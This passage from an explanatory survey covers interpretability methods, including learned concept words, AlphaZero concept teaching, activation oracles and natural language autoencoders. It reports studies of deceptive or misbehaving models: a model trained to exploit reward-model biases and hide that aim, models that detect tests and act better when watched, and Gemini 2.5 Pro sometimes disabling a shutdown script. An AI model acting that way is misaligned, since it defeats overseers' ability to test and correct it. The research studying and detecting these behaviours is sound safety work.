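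Madsen, Ismail and colleagues limit their guarantee to the model's last step and do not claim that people can understand the entire model. They separate two things the guarantee could mean, that the predictions are correct and that the labels are complete. If the direction labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, the model's arithmetic still correctly predicts what happens when someone turns "sports" down, but the label is incomplete. The discovered concepts don't start with labels, so somebody has to interpret them afterwards, like the directions from a sparse autoencoder.

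## Teaching people the model's concepts

Concept layers change a model so that it computes with concepts people already have. Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and teach people the model's concepts. In chess, for example, most beginners don't notice a fork, where one piece attacks two others, until somebody explains it. The word then replaces a long description.

Hewitt and colleagues want people to learn a model's concepts like this, with a new word for each. They point to the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised expert players, and AlphaGo went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move was based on a general pattern that people had never noticed and still haven't identified.

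In *Position* (2025), Ayonrinde reaches a similar view from mechanistic interpretability. A good explanation has to be faithful, understandable to its reader and well communicated, and Ayonrinde thinks the field has worked mainly on faithfulness. The proposed remedy, "concept enrichment", uses the model's representations to teach the reader new concepts. A reader who can't follow a faithful explanation may need to learn the concepts in it rather than be given a simpler one.

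### Why coin new words?

Hewitt and colleagues mostly accept the objection that people can already describe anything with the words they have, if they use enough of them, but reply that long descriptions are hard to combine. Without the word "house", nobody could form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

Hewitt and colleagues also expect the need for reusable words to keep explanations at a sensible level of detail. No language has a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one particular table, because nobody would use it twice. They compare a complete map of a network's circuits to such a word, and tests of its outputs alone to the word "thing", which conveys almost nothing because it applies to everything.

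New words may also keep researchers from seeing human concepts in a model that doesn't have them. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron", whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

People can't learn what a name refers to from the name alone, so Hewitt and colleagues want to start teaching with concepts just beyond what the learner already understands. They take this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

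### How to make a word

A language model first looks up each piece of text in a table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a row to this table for a word that has never occurred in any text, and train only that row.

1. Take ordinary requests and add a sentence with the new word, such as "Give me a ~short answer."
2. Pair each request with a preferred answer, which has the intended quality, and a rejected answer, which lacks it.
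3. Adjust the new embedding to make the preferred answers more likely, and keep the rest of the model frozen.

A version of the method from later the same year minimises

```
−log σ(β · [gain(preferred) − gain(rejected)]) − log σ(β · gain(preferred))
```

The gain of an answer is how much training has raised the logarithm of its probability, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term favours preferred answers over rejected ones. The second stops training from achieving this by making both less likely. Training changes nothing beyond the new word, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever that word is absent.

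The method works in both directions. To teach the model a human concept, people choose the preferred answers. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for variety and tested it by asking the model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number picked at random. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied. (*Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a variant that trains the embedding on written definitions of a concept instead of examples.)

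To learn a concept from the model, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own answers to each request, then trained a word, "good_M", on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for an "extremely good_M" one, but refused and warned about hazardous ingredients when asked for an "extremely not good_M" one. Refusals were often among the answers it had scored lowest. Over 50 samples of each kind, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good_M" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good_M" answers.

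So they learned something about Gemma's scoring from the word, but they had to work it out by reading the answers, and they could have learned the same thing by reading the scored answers directly. The experiment also doesn't show that Gemma computes "good_M" as an internal feature, because the researchers created the embedding themselves. Hewitt and colleagues say that new words don't solve the faithfulness problem. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful.

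### Do the words work?

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple qualities, such as flattery, wrong answers and one-sentence answers. On average, adding the word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples, but the word for long answers closed only 36%.

They then asked the model what its new words meant. To check a reply, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The model's longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, and its first one-word synonym closed 25%. One synonym for the "single sentence" word was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Few people would guess that effect from the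 English word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, and they show that a model's plain English may not mean what it seems to mean. Some of the same researchers still want to use conversation with models as a method. *Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes building on models' growing ability to explain themselves.

All seven qualities already had English names, so it isn't clear what the new words added. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared two new words with ordinary instructions on Mistral 7B.

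| Prompt | Gap closed, short answers | Gap closed, answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The instruction did about as well for short answers and better for children's answers. The last row is also evidence that new words don't combine as easily as old ones, although Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations.

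A concept that has no name provides a better test. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained one new word for shorter answers, one for answers containing numbers, and one for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability. They could then ask for different combinations of the three, whereas giving the model a few examples in the prompt generally failed to produce the more probable answers. This shows that a new word can let people control a quality they have no word for. It doesn't give them an understanding of that quality, because they still can't say what the more probable answers have in common.

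A new token also doesn't automatically mean the same as its English label. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the English label for a reckless trait raised the odds of a reckless answer at least fiftyfold. The trained token raised them two- to fivefold on the model Qwen and not at all on Gemma. The token had a different purpose, protecting models during later training, so its weak effect isn't a failure of the method described above.

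### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a model's concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that strong players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters without using new words.

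AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The search settles on one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept accounts for the choice, and that it corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. They looked for it by solving this problem:

```
minimise    |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …
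such that   v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)   at every step t
```

Here z⁺(t) is the activation t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻(t) is the activation at the same point in a worse line. The concept must therefore be at least as strong in the chosen line all the way along. If the point of the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum sets most entries of v to zero. (Taken literally, v = 0 satisfies every inequality, so the method needs a margin to rule that out.)

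In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to avoid elementary ideas. They also tried the method on chess themes that people had already labelled, and reported that the directions for strategic themes satisfied 92% of the inequalities on new positions. Pushing the activations along a good direction could also make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses the direction.

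Many of the directions represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether a student network could learn each concept, using an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

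The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues checked whether they could reconstruct v more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games, and discarded 27.1% of the remaining concepts. This measures whether an idea is typical of AlphaZero's play, which isn't quite the same as whether grandmasters know it, because a player may know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

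### Four grandmasters

All four players had won world titles of some kind. Each worked on three or four concepts, which varied by player. They first attempted about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
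|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of the black king, then retreated it to the same square. That pawn move weakens the king so much that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". He solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

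Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what this puzzle has in common with the others on the same concept. They could only relate the concept to known ones, such as gaining space. The grandmaster may therefore have learned to use a concept that nobody could put into words.

The sample is too small to say much about how well the teaching worked. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but those counts can't produce a standard error below about 0.3. The average gain is probably real, but much less certain than the published standard error implies.

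The cause of the gain is less clear. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The student networks were compared with a control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, but the grandmasters weren't. Some players may also have learned more than their scores show, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

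### Could people understand everything a model has learned?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand networks that generalise, and they call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version says people can understand everything important about these networks, and the weak version says they can understand most of it. Both apply only if the explanations a model has learned fall within some class of complexity. Both also assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, and aids to memory and thought.

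The conjecture borrows from computer science the idea that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the physicist David Deutsch, suggest that some intelligences may be universal in a similar way, able to understand any other intelligence of the same class. They leave it to others to define the classes. The analogy has a gap, because someone with pencil and paper could simulate a small network by doing its arithmetic without understanding it.

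Some evidence supports the optimists. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network, although nothing in its training encouraged human-like play. So a model can learn human concepts without imitating people. Barbiero and colleagues' point that any function is interpretable in principle adds little to their case, because it assumes a suitable user.

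Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models outperform people in more fields. They also don't think people will ever be able to reason about adversarial examples. If they are right, the patterns behind such examples are good candidates for what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts.

The chess study is weaker evidence that people can learn a model's concepts than it seems, because Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were easy to teach. Many of the rejected concepts may have been trivial, but nobody tested whether people could learn the other rejected ones.

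A single important alien concept that people could never understand would refute the strong principle. Researchers can show that the model depends on a concept by intervening on the activations, but it is much harder to show that people could never understand it. One grandmaster seemed not to learn AlphaZero's preference for space over material, but he had only four examples and limited time, so this proves little. To refute the weak principle, researchers would have to show that alien concepts account for most of the model's behaviour. As long as "understand" and "most" have no exact definition, a defender can always answer that people need a better teacher or more time.

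Even if people can learn a model's concepts in principle, the time it takes matters in practice. Four of the world's best players each worked through about a dozen puzzles before the final test and made progress on eight concepts. By comparison, Steerling-8B, the language model with a concept layer, has roughly 100,000 discovered directions that start without labels.

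## Translating internal states into ordinary language

Few people will ever have time to learn a hundred thousand unlabelled directions, but researchers can train a second model to translate the first model's concepts into ordinary language. Language models are an obvious choice because they already turn activations into words whenever they write. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which is limited to the features in its dictionary, a language model can combine familiar words to describe concepts that aren't on any fixed list. But language models also write fluent sentences that are false, so the translations need checking.

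### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, usually the one it was copied from. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first question mark is a placeholder. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation they want to ask about at the placeholder's position:

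```
new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖
```

Here v is the activation under study, h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers get equal weight. The oracle then writes an answer as a chatbot would.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about an instruction given to the model, such as an order to act like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The rest asked for the words just before or after the activation.

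The oracles could also find information that wasn't in the text. In one test, versions of the model Gemma had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though the oracle hadn't been trained on activations from models with secrets. The oracles equalled or beat every other method on three of four such tests.

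Training data limits activation oracles because researchers must already know the answers to the training questions they write. They know what instruction they gave and whether a review is positive, but they rarely know what a model is working out partway through a task, which is what they most want to ask about. An oracle can often answer questions about a text by recovering the words near the activation and reasoning from them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to it. It also found that answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that oracles confidently gave made-up details when pushed to be specific.

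Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) think the usual training questions encourage guessing. Many are about details of a complicated prompt that the activation may not contain, and the oracle has to answer anyway. They made new questions from the model's own written reasoning. Another language model cut the reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part, but might be answerable from the model's activations on it. Training on these questions raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

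The improved oracles still often invented details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. In the secret-word game, this increased accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but enough answers agreed in only 19.4% of cases.

Researchers also have to think of the right question to ask an oracle, and the question can suggest an answer. If they ask whether a model has inferred that the user is Russian, the oracle may say yes just because that sounds plausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives this as a reason to prefer a method that doesn't require a question.

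### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, the compressed version is a short English text.

1. Run a text through the target model, which is the model to be explained, and record the activation h at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. Scale it to length 1.
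2. Give h to the *verbaliser*, a copy of the target model that receives it in place of a word. The verbaliser writes four or five short snippets describing h.
3. Give only this text to the *reconstructor*, another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that h came from. The reconstructor outputs ĥ, its estimate of h.
4. Train both copies to reduce the distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns from the error directly, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

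The loss L is the average squared distance, and researchers usually report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

```
L   = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²
FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)
```

Here h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the mean. Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8) and its reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance between them is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the average squared distance over many activations is also 0.08, and always predicting the mean would give an average of 0.4, then the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

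At first, plain copies of the target model wrote nonsense because they had never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by showing Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asking what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these answers from the target model's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the answers. This initial training typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training on the reconstruction error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

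This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The reconstructor could learn to decode gibberish, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. A penalty for moving too far from the style of the warm start helps keep the descriptions in English.

The English descriptions could still contain a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning, though the descriptions could still be wrong.

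### Editing the description to change the output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed every "rabbit" in the description to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break.

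With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. A more direct test, replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, didn't change the rhyme at all in Opus 4.6 but did in a smaller model.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. When the experimenters changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd answers became much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward.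 *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the activation affects the answer but points out that the edit may work like a new instruction, in which case the experiment doesn't show that the original activation was a belief.

The descriptions were most convincing when they led researchers to evidence that didn't depend on the NLA. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions of the model's internal states mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the answer began, sometimes before the text contained any obvious clue. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found such examples.

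It is harder to check whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. During one safety test, the model's written reasoning never mentioned being tested, but a description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports descriptions of this kind for 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers made the tests more realistic, and it rose or fell when they pushed the activations towards or away from "this is a test". So the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use. That could be a belief about being tested, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that it could just be a sign that the text looks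 artificial.

### How many of the statements are true?

Researchers can't check a description of a model's internal state against a known correct answer, but they can check its claims about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions for Opus 4.6 into separate statements and compare them with the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes the study as finding that the text supported 64% of statements about its theme, 28% of those about a particular person or thing, and 24% of those about details. The false statements were usually still related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a specific source that the text didn't mention.

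Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for their themes and trusting statements more when they recur at several nearby words, because recurring statements were more often true.

They also tested whether the reconstructor could pick out the false statements by deleting one statement at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, deleting a true statement increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the results were so noisy that they call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same with further training, though one might expect it to fall if true statements help reconstruction more.

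In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found worse results for open models when they checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released. They also gave the descriptions, without the original text, to another language model and tested what it could work out from them.

| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked out of ten | Statements unsupported or contradicted |
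|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can therefore be useful even if most of its statements are false. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but it included three different names, all wrong. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, false statements became more common as reconstruction improved. They reduced this increase by training the reconstructor to recover the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single best guess.

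*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports the most extreme result. It repeated the warm start on Qwen2.5-7B, but used statements that Claude had been asked to make related to each text and completely false. After full training, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with a normal warm start, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A few true elements may have been enough for the reconstructor, since even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. The experiment used a small model and less training data than Anthropic did, but it shows that an NLA can reach a high FVE with almost entirely false descriptions.

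In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) examined 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA. Replacing a claim with a false alternative made the reconstruction noticeably worse in only about 2% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses some claims that do matter. The reconstruction stayed good when descriptions were paraphrased but became much worse when the words that carried the content were removed, so the score seems to depend more on a description's gist than on its specific claims.

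### Identifying an activation without explaining it

These results fit the main argument of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, which is that a text can identify an activation well enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it without describing it correctly. Suppose a description reads "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation, so replacing the second half with a false account of what the activation is for might hardly change the score. An intervention could expose the false account, because that account would predict the wrong effect on the output.

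Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proved a more general version of this point. If a verbaliser swapped "safe" and "dangerous" in every description and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but readers would be badly misled. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that readers learn the truth.

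Denamganaï then tested what readers do learn. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true account and several false versions that changed one or two claims. Other models ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. A score of 0% means they ranked no better than with mismatched evidence, and 100% means a perfect ranking. With descriptions from the Qwen NLA, they scored 58% to 74% at matching an account to the right conversation. At telling the true account from the false versions, a language model scored only 12% with the Qwen descriptions and about 25% with the Gemma descriptions, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. With an activation oracle's answers, the score was 19%.

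### Finding a hidden aim

People can check claims about the input text by reading it, so it matters more whether the descriptions reveal anything else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its early training data included documents about an invented research paper that listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor then had to find out why the model behaved oddly.

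Anthropic's summary reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, even without access to the training data. Auditors without one succeeded in less than 3%, even if they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They turned up features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but nothing for the aim that connected them. (How well they do on tests of their own is a separate matter.)

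The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the misbehaving model and so already contained information about its hidden aim. Researchers trained both tools on ordinary text, but a sparse autoencoder starts without that information. Some of the verbaliser's statements may therefore have come from its own weights and not from the activation. But an NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the activation did affect the descriptions. The source may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the hidden aim, but it matters to anyone who treats the descriptions as an account of particular activations. Most audits failed even with the NLA. Auditors who could search only the model's early training data did well without it, because they soon found the documents about the invented paper.

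*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether NLA descriptions can reveal information that a model has but doesn't report. Qwen3-8B had to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and was more accurate than Qwen was with either. The descriptions therefore revealed information that Qwen couldn't report, though a stronger model could find it without an NLA.

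Bazzani and Mossing also found that every measure improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but later the descriptions contained less information about a book's period and the methods the model used in mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. The descriptions have limited space, and training fills it with whatever helps the reconstructor most. Adding a reward for true statements near the end of training reduced false claims. Using it throughout training made the descriptions vague, which is also a common fault of activation oracles.

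### Answers from a short list of concepts

Natural language autoencoders don't show which part of an activation led to a given statement. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a translator whose answers people can trace. It consists of an encoder and a decoder.

The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions. For each word or piece of a word, it passes only the 16 most active directions to the decoder. The decoder is a language model that uses this list to answer a question, without access to the original activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select directions to suit a particular answer.

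The first stage of training needs no labelled examples. Huang and colleagues split each passage of web text into three parts. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B, processes the first two parts, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder learns to predict the third. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions on the target model's assumptions about its user, such as whether the user is married.

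With enough training, this system predicted the model's assumptions about users' age and gender about as well as a decoder that saw the full activations. But the short list reduced accuracy on some harder tasks. A version that used directions from an ordinary sparse autoencoder did badly, so training the two parts together was important.

In one case, Llama refused a harmful request and gave the user's safety as its reason, while the decoder's answer mentioned legal liability. Huang and colleagues found that some of the active concepts had labels referring to liability. This doesn't prove that liability caused the refusal, but the concepts give researchers particular directions to change in an experiment, whereas an NLA would give them only a written description.

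The labels also need checking, because an automated system writes them. When the model inferred that one user was male, the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", though neither name appeared in the conversation. Someone has to guess that these concepts relate to men.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the system's designers, makes the general argument in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* that researchers should train an AI assistant on a task that requires understanding another model, such as predicting that model's behaviour, and then force the assistant to make what it learned available to people. A short list of concepts is one way to do this, and Steinhardt suggests that logical formulas might be another. On this view, sparse features are useful because people can inspect them, not because they solve the problem of superposition. This reason differs from Ayonrinde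 and Jaburi's because the list doesn't have to match the variables the model computes with, only to be short enough to read and informative enough to predict what the model does.

### Explaining one black box with another

In July 2026, critics objected that researchers who use an NLA are explaining one system they don't understand with another. The verbaliser is as large as the model it describes and just as opaque. A linear probe can also be wrong, but it does one simple calculation and can't produce a made-up explanation. The critics didn't want to abandon the new tools, but they thought people should trust more complex tools less unless there is good evidence that they work. AlphaFold, for example, is complex, but people trust it because experiments have confirmed its predictions.

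Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept part of this. They call the verbaliser a black box and say it could add inferences that go beyond what the activation contains. They recommend using its descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing them in other ways, as they did with the Russian answers.

One reply to the critics was that a claim should be judged by whether it can be tested, not by how simple the tool behind it is. A researcher read the weights of a tiny transformer directly, which is about as transparent as a method can be, and concluded that it had learned to match brackets. A few test sentences showed that this explanation was wrong, because the model only looked for the latest bracket and didn't keep track of how many were open. An opaque tool can also produce a testable claim, such as that a model has already planned to rhyme with "rabbit".

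This is a good answer for claims that make a definite prediction. It helps less with hidden aims and deception, which are among the main reasons for building these tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that researchers know the right answer in those cases only if they planted the aim themselves. For a model in ordinary use, they may have nothing to compare the description with.

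An experiment can sometimes show what a description should include. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then repeated the questions without the hint to see whether it had caused their answers. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had made the difference, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

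## Judging explanations by what they are good for

The critics and the defenders of natural language autoencoders agreed that the explanations a tool produces need testing. Pragmatists also use such tests to choose the vocabulary of an explanation. They will use a human concept, a direction from a sparse autoencoder or the model's own written reasoning, whichever works best on the task, and they don't expect it to be the same one every time.

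Researchers who judge explanations by their usefulness differ over which tasks the explanations should help with. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has technical tasks in mind, such as stopping a model from behaving differently when it is being tested. Researchers who call their approach human-centred mean the tasks of particular people, such as a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis.

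### Why DeepMind stopped trying to explain everything

The DeepMind team used to aim at complete reverse-engineering, which means recovering a network's whole algorithm from its weights and activations. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up this goal because, although interpretability had produced useful partial results, a near-complete account still looked far out of reach.

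Sparse autoencoders were one disappointment because they leave part of every activation unexplained. Larger dictionaries capture new concepts in that remainder, but the team saw no sign of it going away. Interventions are also less informative than they look, because when a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts may compensate (the team calls this self-repair). Current models also write long chains of reasoning, use tools and generate text partly at random, so a single behaviour can be spread over thousands of runs of the network.

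The team also saw no sign that the compute needed to make models interpretable by design would fall enough for the largest systems. Steerling-8B, released two months later with a concept layer that takes fairly little compute, is some evidence to the contrary, but it is a small model by current standards.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues suspect that a network has some clear structure that accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, along with many messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers have made progress in understanding the clear structure but very little in understanding the rules of thumb, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues are content to leave unexplained. Their plan therefore doesn't depend on the strong version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture, that people can understand everything important.

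### Proxy tasks

The team's final goal is for artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people in all areas, to turn out well. Nobody can measure progress towards that directly, so the researchers pick a nearer goal that would help, which they call a North Star. They then pick a proxy task, which they can try on today's models with a clear result. The task must be one where success would make them believe they are closer to the North Star.

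Their main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at detecting tests, and it behaved well when it detected one. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The North Star here is to keep future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it.

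The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. Nanda, Engels and colleagues add that this used the model's internals for control and wasn't really interpretability. If methods are judged by their results, the best one will sometimes be one that explains nothing.

They choose problems where their skills give them an advantage over other safety researchers, and they first try the methods that take the least effort. In one of their studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the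 model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

A proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers supervised by the team compared a model trained to reason at length with the original model it was made from, and found that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". They guessed that the original model could already backtrack and correct itself but was bad at identifying when to do so. To test this, they had the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

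Anthropic's auditing game works on the same principle. One team trained a model to have a hidden aim, and four other teams, who didn't know the aim, had to explain the model's odd behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

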